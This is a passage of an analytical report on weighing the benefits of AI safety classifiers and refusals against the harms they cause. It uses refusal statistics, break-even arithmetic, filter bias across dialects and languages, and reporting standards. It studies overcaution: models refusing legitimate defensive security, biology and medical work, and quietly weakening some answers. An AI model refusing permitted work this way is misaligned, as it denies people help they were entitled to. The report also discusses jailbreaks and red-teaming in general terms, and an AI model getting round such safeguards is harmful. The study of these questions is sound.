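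## Classifiers against rare catastrophic misuse

Coding agents overstep their instructions often enough for companies to collect real examples. Other classifiers guard against something far rarer, such as a person using a model to help build a biological weapon. These classifiers block harmless requests every day, and a developer can count those from its logs. But nobody may ever learn of a rescue, because the catastrophe did not happen. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

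### How two stages reduce refusals

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that separates permitted content, such as school chemistry, from restricted content. A language model writes example conversations from these rules, and the researchers train the classifiers on the examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

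The system refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreaks with the classifiers and 14% without them. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A probe first scores every exchange, which adds almost no computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. If the score is high, a separate language model reads both the request and the answer, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The researchers ran this system on a month of real traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, without acting on its decisions. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the full system would have refused 500, or 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the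 probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals.

The second stage therefore makes it possible to use an oversensitive first stage that uses little compute, but the paper's comparison of four systems shows that it does not make the system refuse less than a strong classifier applied to everything.

| System | Refusals per million exchanges | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts |
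|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Separate classifiers for request and answer** | 730 | 100 | 18.7 |
| **One strong classifier for the whole exchange** | 380 | 150 | 8.9 |
| **Small classifier, then strong classifier** | 360 | 28 | 8.8 |
| **Probe, then probe and strong classifier** | 500 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older design in the table. The common comparison, made in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a different classifier and a small sample. Cunningham and colleagues count every refused query in the 0.05%, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Most were probably harmless, since few people ask for help with weapons, but 500 per million is strictly an upper limit on harmless refusals.

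### Refusals on newer models

Classifiers on Anthropic's more capable models interrupt more people. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. At a rate of 0.05% per exchange, a session of 20 exchanges would have only a 1% chance of a refusal. But the response on Fable 5 is milder, because the system passes a flagged request to a weaker model and tells the user.

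A fallback can still cause a task to fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a more direct measurement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards, and it scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. That is about one more failure in every 20 tasks, and paddo describes the tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity.

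Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the company rewrote its rules. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. OpenAI found that, on difficult requests, GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol and responded more safely to harmful ones.

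These averages don't show how unevenly the interventions are distributed across subjects. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on roughly 8% of tasks in one broad set of tests, while another tester saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

A count of harms should include every harmless request that a classifier blocks, including those the developer meant to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models defines a false positive more narrowly, as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. This excludes the "safety margin", a band of harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Under this definition, a developer could reduce its false positives by widening the margin, even though more people would lose a legitimate answer.

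Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with a further restriction that weakened certain answers without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests per million. Users can't report a harm they don't know about, so only the developer could count any harms the restriction caused.

### How likely the catastrophe must be

A classifier breaks even when the expected loss it prevents equals the cost of its refusals. If it makes R harmless refusals a year at a cost of c each, and a catastrophe would cost L, it must lower the annual probability of that catastrophe by at least

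R·c / L.

This is the net benefit rule with a very large benefit and a very small probability. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic. If there are a billion exchanges a year and 0.05% are refused, there are 500,000 refusals a year. All the refused requests are assumed to be harmless, and each life is valued at $10 million. A refusal might cost $1 if the user only has to rephrase a question, or $100 if a professional loses an hour or more of work.

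| Deaths in the catastrophe | $1 per refusal | $10 per refusal | $100 per refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **100** | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| **10,000** | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| **1,000,000** | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200,000 |

Each entry is the smallest reduction in the annual probability of a catastrophe that would justify the refusals. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year without the classifier. A classifier that stopped half of such attacks would lower that chance by 1 in 20,000 and just break even at $10 per refusal. If most attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the reduction would be smaller and the classifier would not break even.

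The required reduction rises in proportion to the number of refusals. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, every probability in the table would be 7.6 times as high. The classifiers also add computing costs, though these are now small. Anthropic puts them at roughly 1% for the 2026 system on one of its larger models.

A developer choosing a threshold needs a separate calculation for each increase in strictness, because a classifier can be well worth having and still be too strict. If a stricter setting doubled refusals from 500 to 1,000 per million, at a cost of $10 per refusal, it would have to lower the chance of the 10,000-death attack by a further 1 in 20,000 to justify the additional 500.

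### What zero catastrophes can show

No developer can check these probabilities by waiting. If an event has probability q in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

q = 3 / n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an event's probability is about 3/n after n trials without the event. After 300 such trials, for example, the true rate could still be 1%.

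Suppose a classifier has run for three years without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate is then one catastrophe a year, which is not reassuring. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 20,000 a year would take 60,000 years without a catastrophe. Counting exchanges instead of years makes the record look longer but adds no information. Three billion exchanges without a catastrophe give an upper limit of one per billion, which is again one a year if there are a billion exchanges a year. Even a long record would not show that the classifier was responsible, because there might have been no catastrophe without it either.

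Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system on purpose, produces more events to count. For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. The testers found no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. By the rule of three, the true rate of finding one could still be as high as one in 66,000 attempts, or one in about 580 hours, which is less than four months of full-time work for one person.

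Even these limits hold only if attackers resemble the testers. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the version with a small classifier followed by a strong one, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

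Comparisons between versions are also uncertain. Testers count an attack as a serious weakness if it gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found one in the 2026 system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. The newer rate is about a quarter of the older one, but with only one weakness found in the newer system, the difference could be due to chance (one-sided p ≈ 0.15).

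Red-teaming mainly measures how well a classifier resists attempts to get around it. The testers were not going to build a weapon, so blocking them averted no catastrophe. To estimate catastrophes averted, a developer would also need to know how many capable people try, how much the model's help improves their chances, and how many would find that help elsewhere. The same red-team results are compatible with very different estimates. Suppose the classifier stops 95% of capable groups. If one such group tries every ten years and the model would raise its chance of success by one percentage point, the classifier prevents about one catastrophe in a thousand years. If a group tries every year and the model would raise its chance by ten points, the classifier prevents about one per decade.

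Replaying a real incident comes closer to showing a rescue, because the threat is known to have been real. After retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented a past incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a test still can't show what would have happened after a block, since the next attempt might have taken another route.

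### The dispute over counting

Someone who favours strict classifiers could fairly object that estimates based on blocked requests give too much weight to the harms, because the logs record refusals but miss most of the benefit. Suppose ten people a year would seek a model's help with a weapon if it had no safeguards, and the classifier's reputation deters eight of them. The logs would show two blocked attempts, although the classifier had kept the model from helping ten people. But the classifier would not have prevented any harm if all ten turned to an equally useful model without safeguards.

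Attackers also adapt, so neither the base rate nor the catch rate stays fixed. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within weeks of the launch, a technique for getting around its safeguards had prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the updated classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is little evidence of how well it will block the next one. Once a method becomes public, thousands of people can use it, so misses are clustered rather than independent.

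A classifier's catch rate may matter less than how long a bypass takes to find and how quickly the developer can close it. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks. This reduces users' privacy, which a count of refusals doesn't measure, but the same records help Anthropic find false positives.

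The last part of the objection is that one miss may outweigh millions of refusals. On the table's assumptions, including $10 per refusal, an attack that killed 10,000 people would be as bad as 10 billion refusals. But severity alone can't justify a particular threshold, because the same argument would support blocking every biology question or never releasing the model. The developer still has to say how much each additional refusal lowers the risk.

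Every threshold implies a judgment of this kind. Suppose a stricter setting adds a million refusals a year and lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. A developer who chooses it is treating the catastrophe as at least as bad as a trillion refusals. If the developer publishes that weight, biologists and security experts can argue that it is too high or too low. When Anthropic explained why it blocked almost all biology queries, it said only that misuse could be catastrophic, which gave outsiders nothing specific to dispute.

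Refusals can also lead to deaths. At $10 million per life, a cost of $10 per refusal is equivalent to one death per million refusals. That rate is not absurd if some of the refused requests concern a patient's treatment or a security flaw in a hospital's computers. Anthropic acknowledges that its safety margin blocks some defensive security work, and with Fable 5.1 it began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A classifier that delays repairs to widely used software could even make a different catastrophe more likely.

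The harm also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Anthropic argues that without the broad biology classifier it would have had to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months. A biologist whose question went to the weaker model lost nothing compared with that delay, but lost two months of better answers compared with a release under the narrower August classifier. Anthropic says the August version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content. If it catches as much as the launch version did, the only benefit of most earlier biology fallbacks was to give Anthropic time to build the narrower classifier.

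The objectors are right that nobody can calculate a credible number needed to treat for a catastrophe that has never happened, but the harms still need counting, because a range of assumptions can show when the disagreement matters. Suppose there are a billion exchanges, in sessions of 20. The 2026 classifier would refuse 500,000 exchanges, while a classifier that intervened in 5% of sessions, about the launch rate for Fable 5, would interrupt 2.5 million sessions. If each refusal or interruption costs $10, the first classifier would have to lower the annual chance of a 10,000-death attack by 1 in 20,000 to justify its harms, and the second by 1 in 4,000. Someone who thinks that either classifier lowers the chance by 1 in 10,000 should therefore keep the first and loosen the second, while someone who thinks that Fable 5's greater abilities make the reduction 1 in 1,000 should keep both.

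## When one group gains and another loses

An intervention can do more good than harm overall and still leave one group of users much worse off. Suppose a monitor covers 100,000 interactions by general users and 10,000 by security professionals.

| | General users | Security professionals | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rescues** | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| **Harms** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Net** | +60 | −58 | +2 |
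| **Interactions per rescue (NNT for a rescue)** | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,078 |
| **Interactions per harm (NNH)** | 2,500 | 167 | 1,100 |

The pooled net gain of 2 describes neither group. Switching the intervention off for professionals would lose 2 rescues but avoid 60 harms, raising the total to +60. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of users, so about 350 more interactions by professionals would turn it negative even if the intervention worked the same way.

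### Why the balance differs

These figures, also invented, would produce the results above.

| | General users | Security professionals |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Would end badly without the intervention** | 250 (0.25%) | 5 (0.05%) |
| **Flagged, of those** | 200 | 4 |
| **Rescued, of those flagged** | 100 | 2 |
| **Would end well but flagged** | 200 (0.2%) | 200 (2%) |
| **Spoiled, of those flagged** | 40 | 60 |

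The base rate is five times lower among professionals, so there is less to rescue. The monitor's false-positive rate is ten times higher, perhaps because their ordinary work uses the vocabulary of attacks. The response also does more damage, spoiling 30% of the good interactions it touches instead of 20%. (The balance can vary between agent models too, as it did in the study by Vasudev and colleagues.)

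Cutting the monitor's false-positive rate for professionals to 0.2% would reduce harms to them from 60 to 6, which is still more than the 2 rescues. If the response also became as mild for them as for other users, 4 harms would remain. At this base rate, the intervention would harm professionals more often than it rescues them, even if the monitor and the response worked equally well for both groups.

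The balance also depends on how much each outcome matters. If one rescue outweighs more than 30 harms, both groups gain. A harm can also be worse for one group than for another. For example, the same refusal may delay a student by a few minutes and a company under attack by several hours.

Medical researchers have built guidance around differences in base rate. The Predictive Approaches to Treatment Effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement, which Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues introduce in an abstract for the 2020 symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, advises researchers to predict each patient's outcomes from several characteristics at once instead of relying on the average for the whole trial. In Cook and Sackett's blood-pressure example, the drugs cut the risk of a stroke by 40% for both higher-risk and lower-risk patients, but doctors had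 to treat 13 higher-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 lower-risk patients. If a side effect is equally common in both groups, lower-risk patients can lose more than they gain.

Records of ordinary care can show the same pattern. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compares two kinds of blood-pressure drug and finds that the choice between them made a negligible absolute difference to the main outcomes of patients at low risk of a heart attack.

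AI evaluators could adapt the method by using information available before the alarm to estimate each run's chance of ending badly. They would then sort the runs into four risk bands, as *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* does with patients in a stroke trial, and count the rescues and harms in each. Sorting by risk also works for people who belong to several groups at once, such as a security professional who writes in Arabic.

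### Dialects and languages

Safety filters can misread a dialect and either block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) started with 4,616 image-generation requests in standard American English, about half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, keeping the content the same.

The open-source filter NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's Moderation API mostly erred by missing harmful requests, catching 30.0% of them in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Random typos that altered the requests to a similar degree did not explain the differences.

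NSFW-T flagged two dialects too often, and the bias against each needs a different remedy. In African American English, the average scores of harmless and harmful requests rose by almost the same amount (0.14 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a higher threshold for that dialect might undo much of the bias. In Chicano English, harmless requests rose by 0.23 and harmful ones by only 0.05, so the filter was worse at telling them apart, and moving the threshold would mostly replace one kind of error with another. Retraining on equal numbers of examples from each variety removed the bias. But people who speak these dialects may write differently from a language model, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

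Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error in eleven languages. The harmless test messages, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, resembled hate speech, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. The table shows two of the five filters they tested.

| Filter | Language | Harmless messages flagged | Hateful messages missed |
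|---|---|---:|---:|
| **Qwen3Guard (8B)** | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| **PolyGuard** | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters miss far more hate in Hindi than in English, yet they would appear to treat Hindi speakers best if we counted only false positives. PolyGuard had more false positives and missed more hate in Arabic than in English. Native Arabic speakers averaged 86% accuracy across the two kinds of message, so the messages were not impossible to judge.

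A better filter can also widen the gap between languages. Moving from the smallest version of Qwen3Guard to the 8B version raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, close to chance.

These percentages are much higher than ordinary users would experience because the researchers used deliberately confusing messages. The two filters in the table are designed to judge requests to a language model, not hate speech. Neither this study nor the one on dialects measures harm in the sense of a spoiled outcome. That harm would depend on whether a flag deletes a message or only sends it to a reviewer.

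### Professionals refused legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students wrote while defending computer networks in a US college competition. All were legitimate, but three language models refused or only vaguely answered 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about strengthening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software, and zero for reading activity logs.

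Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. The rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words and that these made up roughly one refusal in eight, so the words cannot explain most refusals. A classifier based only on whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation could barely predict refusals (AUROC 0.57), while one that used the overall meaning of the text did much better (0.83).

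Students who said they had permission were refused more often than the others, at a rate of 21.8% against 11.6%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. Removing the claims from refused requests lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a refused request can succeed on a second attempt even if unchanged.

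The three models date from 2024, so current refusal rates may be quite different, but complaints have continued. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, a blog post from August 2026, describes users of OpenAI's coding tool whose harmless work set off a cybersecurity warning because it contained words such as "token" or "scan". The warning could carry over into unrelated sessions.

There is less evidence about doctors. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) warn in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that filters may flag medical and legal discussions that merely resemble harmful content, and they include harmless healthcare questions in their tests. But these questions come from prepared datasets, so they can't show how often filters block an answer that a doctor at work needed for a patient.

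### Adults taken for minors

In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system uses signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times of day it is active. If the system predicts that the user is a minor, or the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can remove the limits by giving a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, which deletes it within seven days.

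When the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult loses access to some content and has to give up some privacy to get it back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints about both. A minor mistaken for an adult loses the protection altogether. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that this happened to about 12% of minors.

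The balance also depends on how many adults the system misjudges, and OpenAI's help page gives no error rate. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system misjudges 5% of adults. It would then treat 12 of the 100 minors as adults and 45 of the 900 adults as minors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake is, and misjudging one minor could easily matter more than inconveniencing four adults.

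Developers also need a default for people they know little about. OpenAI applies its teen protections, which restricts more adults with new accounts. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers age from Chinese conversations. The system classes the speaker as not a minor when the evidence is insufficient, so more children who reveal little about themselves go undetected.

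Other ways of estimating age have uneven errors too. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* that audio models judged children under 13 to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, depending on the model and test. The US standards agency NIST found that the accuracy of estimating age from a face varies with gender and region of birth, among other factors. Some adults may therefore find it harder than others to use a selfie to correct a mistaken age estimate. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that these gaps are shrinking in the newest algorithms.

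### People in distress

Even a correct alarm can lead to harm for someone thinking about suicide if the chatbot responds badly. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, cites evidence that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. An evaluator who counts every refusal as a success could therefore record a harm as a rescue. *DistressBench* instead scores replies on 6,901 criteria written by clinicians. The best model met the standard for calming the situation 74.6% of the time, while the median was 46.0%.

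Missed alarms are also a problem. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media in which adults posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. Conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder went on for up to an hour without an alert to the parent. *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a study by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate found such alerts varied across four countries.

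More sensitive alerts would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alerts, which these tests were not designed to count. A false alert might make a teenager less willing to confide in anyone. Even a correct one could make things worse if the parent is causing the distress. To find out how often either happens, evaluators would need to follow up alerts in real use, with the families' agreement.

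### Equal error rates or equal meaning

Even if a monitor is required to have the same error rates in every group, an alarm can indicate a different level of risk in each. In the invented example, suppose the monitor catches 80% of bad endings and flags 0.2% of good interactions in both groups. Among general users, 200 of 400 alarms (50%) would be correct, but among professionals only 4 of 24 (17%) would be.

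To make half of the professionals' alarms correct without catching fewer bad endings, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate for professionals to 0.04%, which would make the error rates unequal again.

This conflict is general. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated in each group, the average score of people with the bad outcome should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova (2017) derived a related formula for alarms:

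false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity,

where p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value. If p differs between groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too, unless every alarm is correct.

When the purpose is to decide whether to act, the case for giving a risk score the same meaning in both groups is stronger than the case for matching their error rates. If the response works equally well in both groups and a harm is equally bad in each, using the same threshold on an accurate risk score gives the best total balance of benefit and harm. Forcing the error rates to match would mean acting on some alarms in one group that don't justify a response, or ignoring some in the other that do.

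Calibration alone doesn't make decisions fair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a lending example. If black applicants tend to live in areas with high default rates, a lender could score everyone by area alone, ignoring individual finances. The scores would be calibrated for both black and white applicants, but the lender would still turn away black applicants who could have repaid. A monitor that gave every security professional the same score would have a similar fault.

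### Four ways to set the rules

Keeping one threshold for everyone is simple and requires no information about the user, but it leaves the professionals in the example with a net loss of 58. A different common threshold may not remove the gap. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false-positive rate for African American English than for standard English at nearly every threshold.

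Separate thresholds can correct a score that runs too high for one group, but the system must first work out who belongs to that group. That can be intrusive, and attackers can imitate whichever group has the loosest rules. Adjusting for risk or content avoids some of these problems. *TherapyProbe* (2026) recommends a lower threshold for detecting a crisis when a user's history suggests higher risk. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the request instead of the person, weighing its possible use in an attack against its defensive benefit and how often legitimate users would make it.

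Verified access lets professionals prove who they are. OpenAI has one tier for defensive security work and another for authorised attacks on a company's own systems, such as penetration tests. In the invented example, suppose 70% of the professionals' interactions come from verified accounts, and the intervention is off for those accounts. Harms to professionals would fall from 60 to 18, and the total balance would rise from +2 to about +43. This assumes that nobody steals or misuses a verified account.

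Verification has its own drawbacks. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* reports that approval for the defensive tier typically takes several business days, which is too slow for someone already under attack. False alarms have also locked some users out of verification. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify than employees of large companies.

The remaining option is to let users choose. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that follow rules set by the user, with a separate check before they act. Letting users choose works well when both the benefit and the harm fall on the user, as when an agent might delete the user's own files. It can't protect other people from a malicious user, who would choose the loosest setting. For safeguards that protect others, a developer could let users make them stricter but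 not looser.

### When other people get the benefit

The harms and benefits of age checks can fall on different people. An adult who submits a selfie gains nothing from the teen protections, while teenagers may gain a great deal. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

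The total benefit may well outweigh the harm, but that doesn't settle whether the safeguard is fair to the people it harms. A patient can usually refuse a treatment if the side effects seem too severe, but a safeguard that protects other people would stop working if users could opt out. The developer therefore has a stronger duty to limit the harm to those users, for example by offering a quick appeal, and to show that the benefit to others is real.

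Third parties can also lose, for example when a refusal delays a repair to a hospital's computers. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can turn to models without safeguards, while defenders at large organisations often have to use approved models. If so, a refusal rule could leave the public less safe even though it is meant to protect them. An evaluator who counted only the refused user's lost time would miss most of the harm.

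### False findings in small groups

Anyone who compares enough groups will find one that seems badly served. If a developer runs independent tests on 20 groups that the system treats equally, using the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false finding. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that medical guidelines have long warned about this and recommend analyzing only groups for which there is already evidence of a difference or a strong reason to expect one.

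The gap between the best and worst groups is especially misleading. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. With 100 test messages per language, the best and worst differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points purely by chance. With 400 messages, the gap was still 4.6 points.

They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. The smallest Qwen3Guard model missed 57 points more hate in Hindi than in English, while shuffling produced a gap of about 23 points, so the difference is very likely real. Its false-positive rates in the other ten languages differed by at most 9.9 points, less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so ranking those languages by false positives would not help a developer.

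It takes about 200 messages per language to detect that one language has an error rate of 20% instead of 10%, and about 800 to detect a rate of 15%. Harms are usually much rarer than these errors. In the invented example, a group of 500 interactions with the same harm rate as general users would have an 18% chance of at least one harm. Among 20 such groups, three or four would appear by chance to have at least five times the normal rate.

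Small samples can hide a real problem too. If a group of 500 had the professionals' much higher harm rate, the developer would expect three harms but see none about 5% of the time. If the developer has good reason to suspect that a small group is badly served, it should collect more data from that group before ruling this out.

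## What a laboratory should report

AI companies publish a good deal about how well their safeguards stop attacks, but much less about the good work those safeguards spoil. A useful report would count both rescues and harms in the same set of runs, broken down by user group, and state what the safeguard was compared with. Companies could collect much of this data in tests they already run.

### What companies publish now

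The table shows what four common figures leave out.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Catch rate** | Dangerous cases that set off an alarm | Whether the response changed the ending |
| **Attack success rate** | Attacks that succeed with the safeguard on | How many would have failed without it |
| **Refusal or fallback rate** | Requests or sessions that the safeguard interrupts | Whether the request was harmless, and whether the user still got what they needed |
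| **Change in a benchmark score** | The net difference in completed tasks | How many tasks the safeguard rescued and how many it spoiled |

None of these figures gives the number of rescues or harms. Anthropic's miss and false-block rates for auto mode don't either, because they measure only the classifier's decisions. An attack success rate comes closest to a count of rescues, but only if the company also publishes the rate with the safeguard switched off.

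When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in a test based on a real security incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Because this compares two models, it doesn't show what the safeguards contribute. For that, OpenAI would have to test one model with and without them, and report how often it finished legitimate tasks each way. A laboratory that reports zero events should also report the number of attempts. *False Floors* (2026), a study of systems that route requests according to their risk, points out that zero events in 130 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%.

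Anthropic is unusually well placed to count harms, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic could run the same harmless tasks several times on both and count those that only Mythos completes reliably. Comparing pass rates on different tasks is not a substitute. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that, in one set of agent tests, the earlier Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while 17.6% of the tasks that its safeguards diverted to an older model ended in a pass. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap does not measure harm.

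Even an attack success rate depends on the scoring. An automated judge usually decides whether an attack succeeded, as Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) shows how much the rules vary. One rule counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of 37 refusal phrases. Another has a language model rate the response's harm from 1 to 5 and counts a score of 3 or more as a success, while the strictest version requires a 5. A rambling answer that neither refuses nor helps would be a successful attack under the first rule and a failed one under the strictest. Readers can't compare two companies' rates without knowing which rule each used.

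Companies' plans also concentrate on attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the evidence OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards are robust, including how often testers with given resources succeed, how common jailbreaks have been in past use, and the results of jailbreak bounties. A safeguard that refused every request would do very well on all of these. The focus is understandable, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate. But AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, asks which measures of a safeguard's effectiveness should guide decisions about releasing a model, and those measures should include counts of the harms a safeguard causes.

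### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice gives priority to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

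These duties concern dangers from the model, so a developer could probably meet all of them without counting any runs that a safeguard spoiled. The duties don't discourage such a count either, and Emmerson and colleagues point out that the EU Act doesn't specify which technical evaluations providers must use. A company could therefore include these harms in its evidence without waiting for the law to change.

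### What medicine asks for

Medical researchers have more detailed rules. Under CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, they should report all important harms in each group. Under its harms extension, updated as CONSORT Harms 2022, they should also define the harms and explain how they looked for them. Without that explanation, readers might mistake a lack of reported harms for evidence of safety. If Anthropic had counted only complaints, the restriction that weakened some of Fable 5's answers without notice would have seemed harmless.

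A laboratory should also report how many users switch a safeguard off, just as trial reports should show how many patients stopped treatment because of side effects. Without this number, a safeguard can appear to improve over time merely because the people it interrupted most have switched it off.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical studies of AI systems that advise doctors, recommends that researchers identify the version they tested and any changes made during the study. This makes it harder to present an old version's error rate as that of a new one. The guideline also recommends reporting errors and how closely users followed the advice, because good advice doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

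Summaries of medical evidence often give the expected number of events per 1,000 people with and without treatment. Relative figures can make a small effect look large. In the prostate trial, the 13% fall in prostate cancer deaths meant about 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 men.

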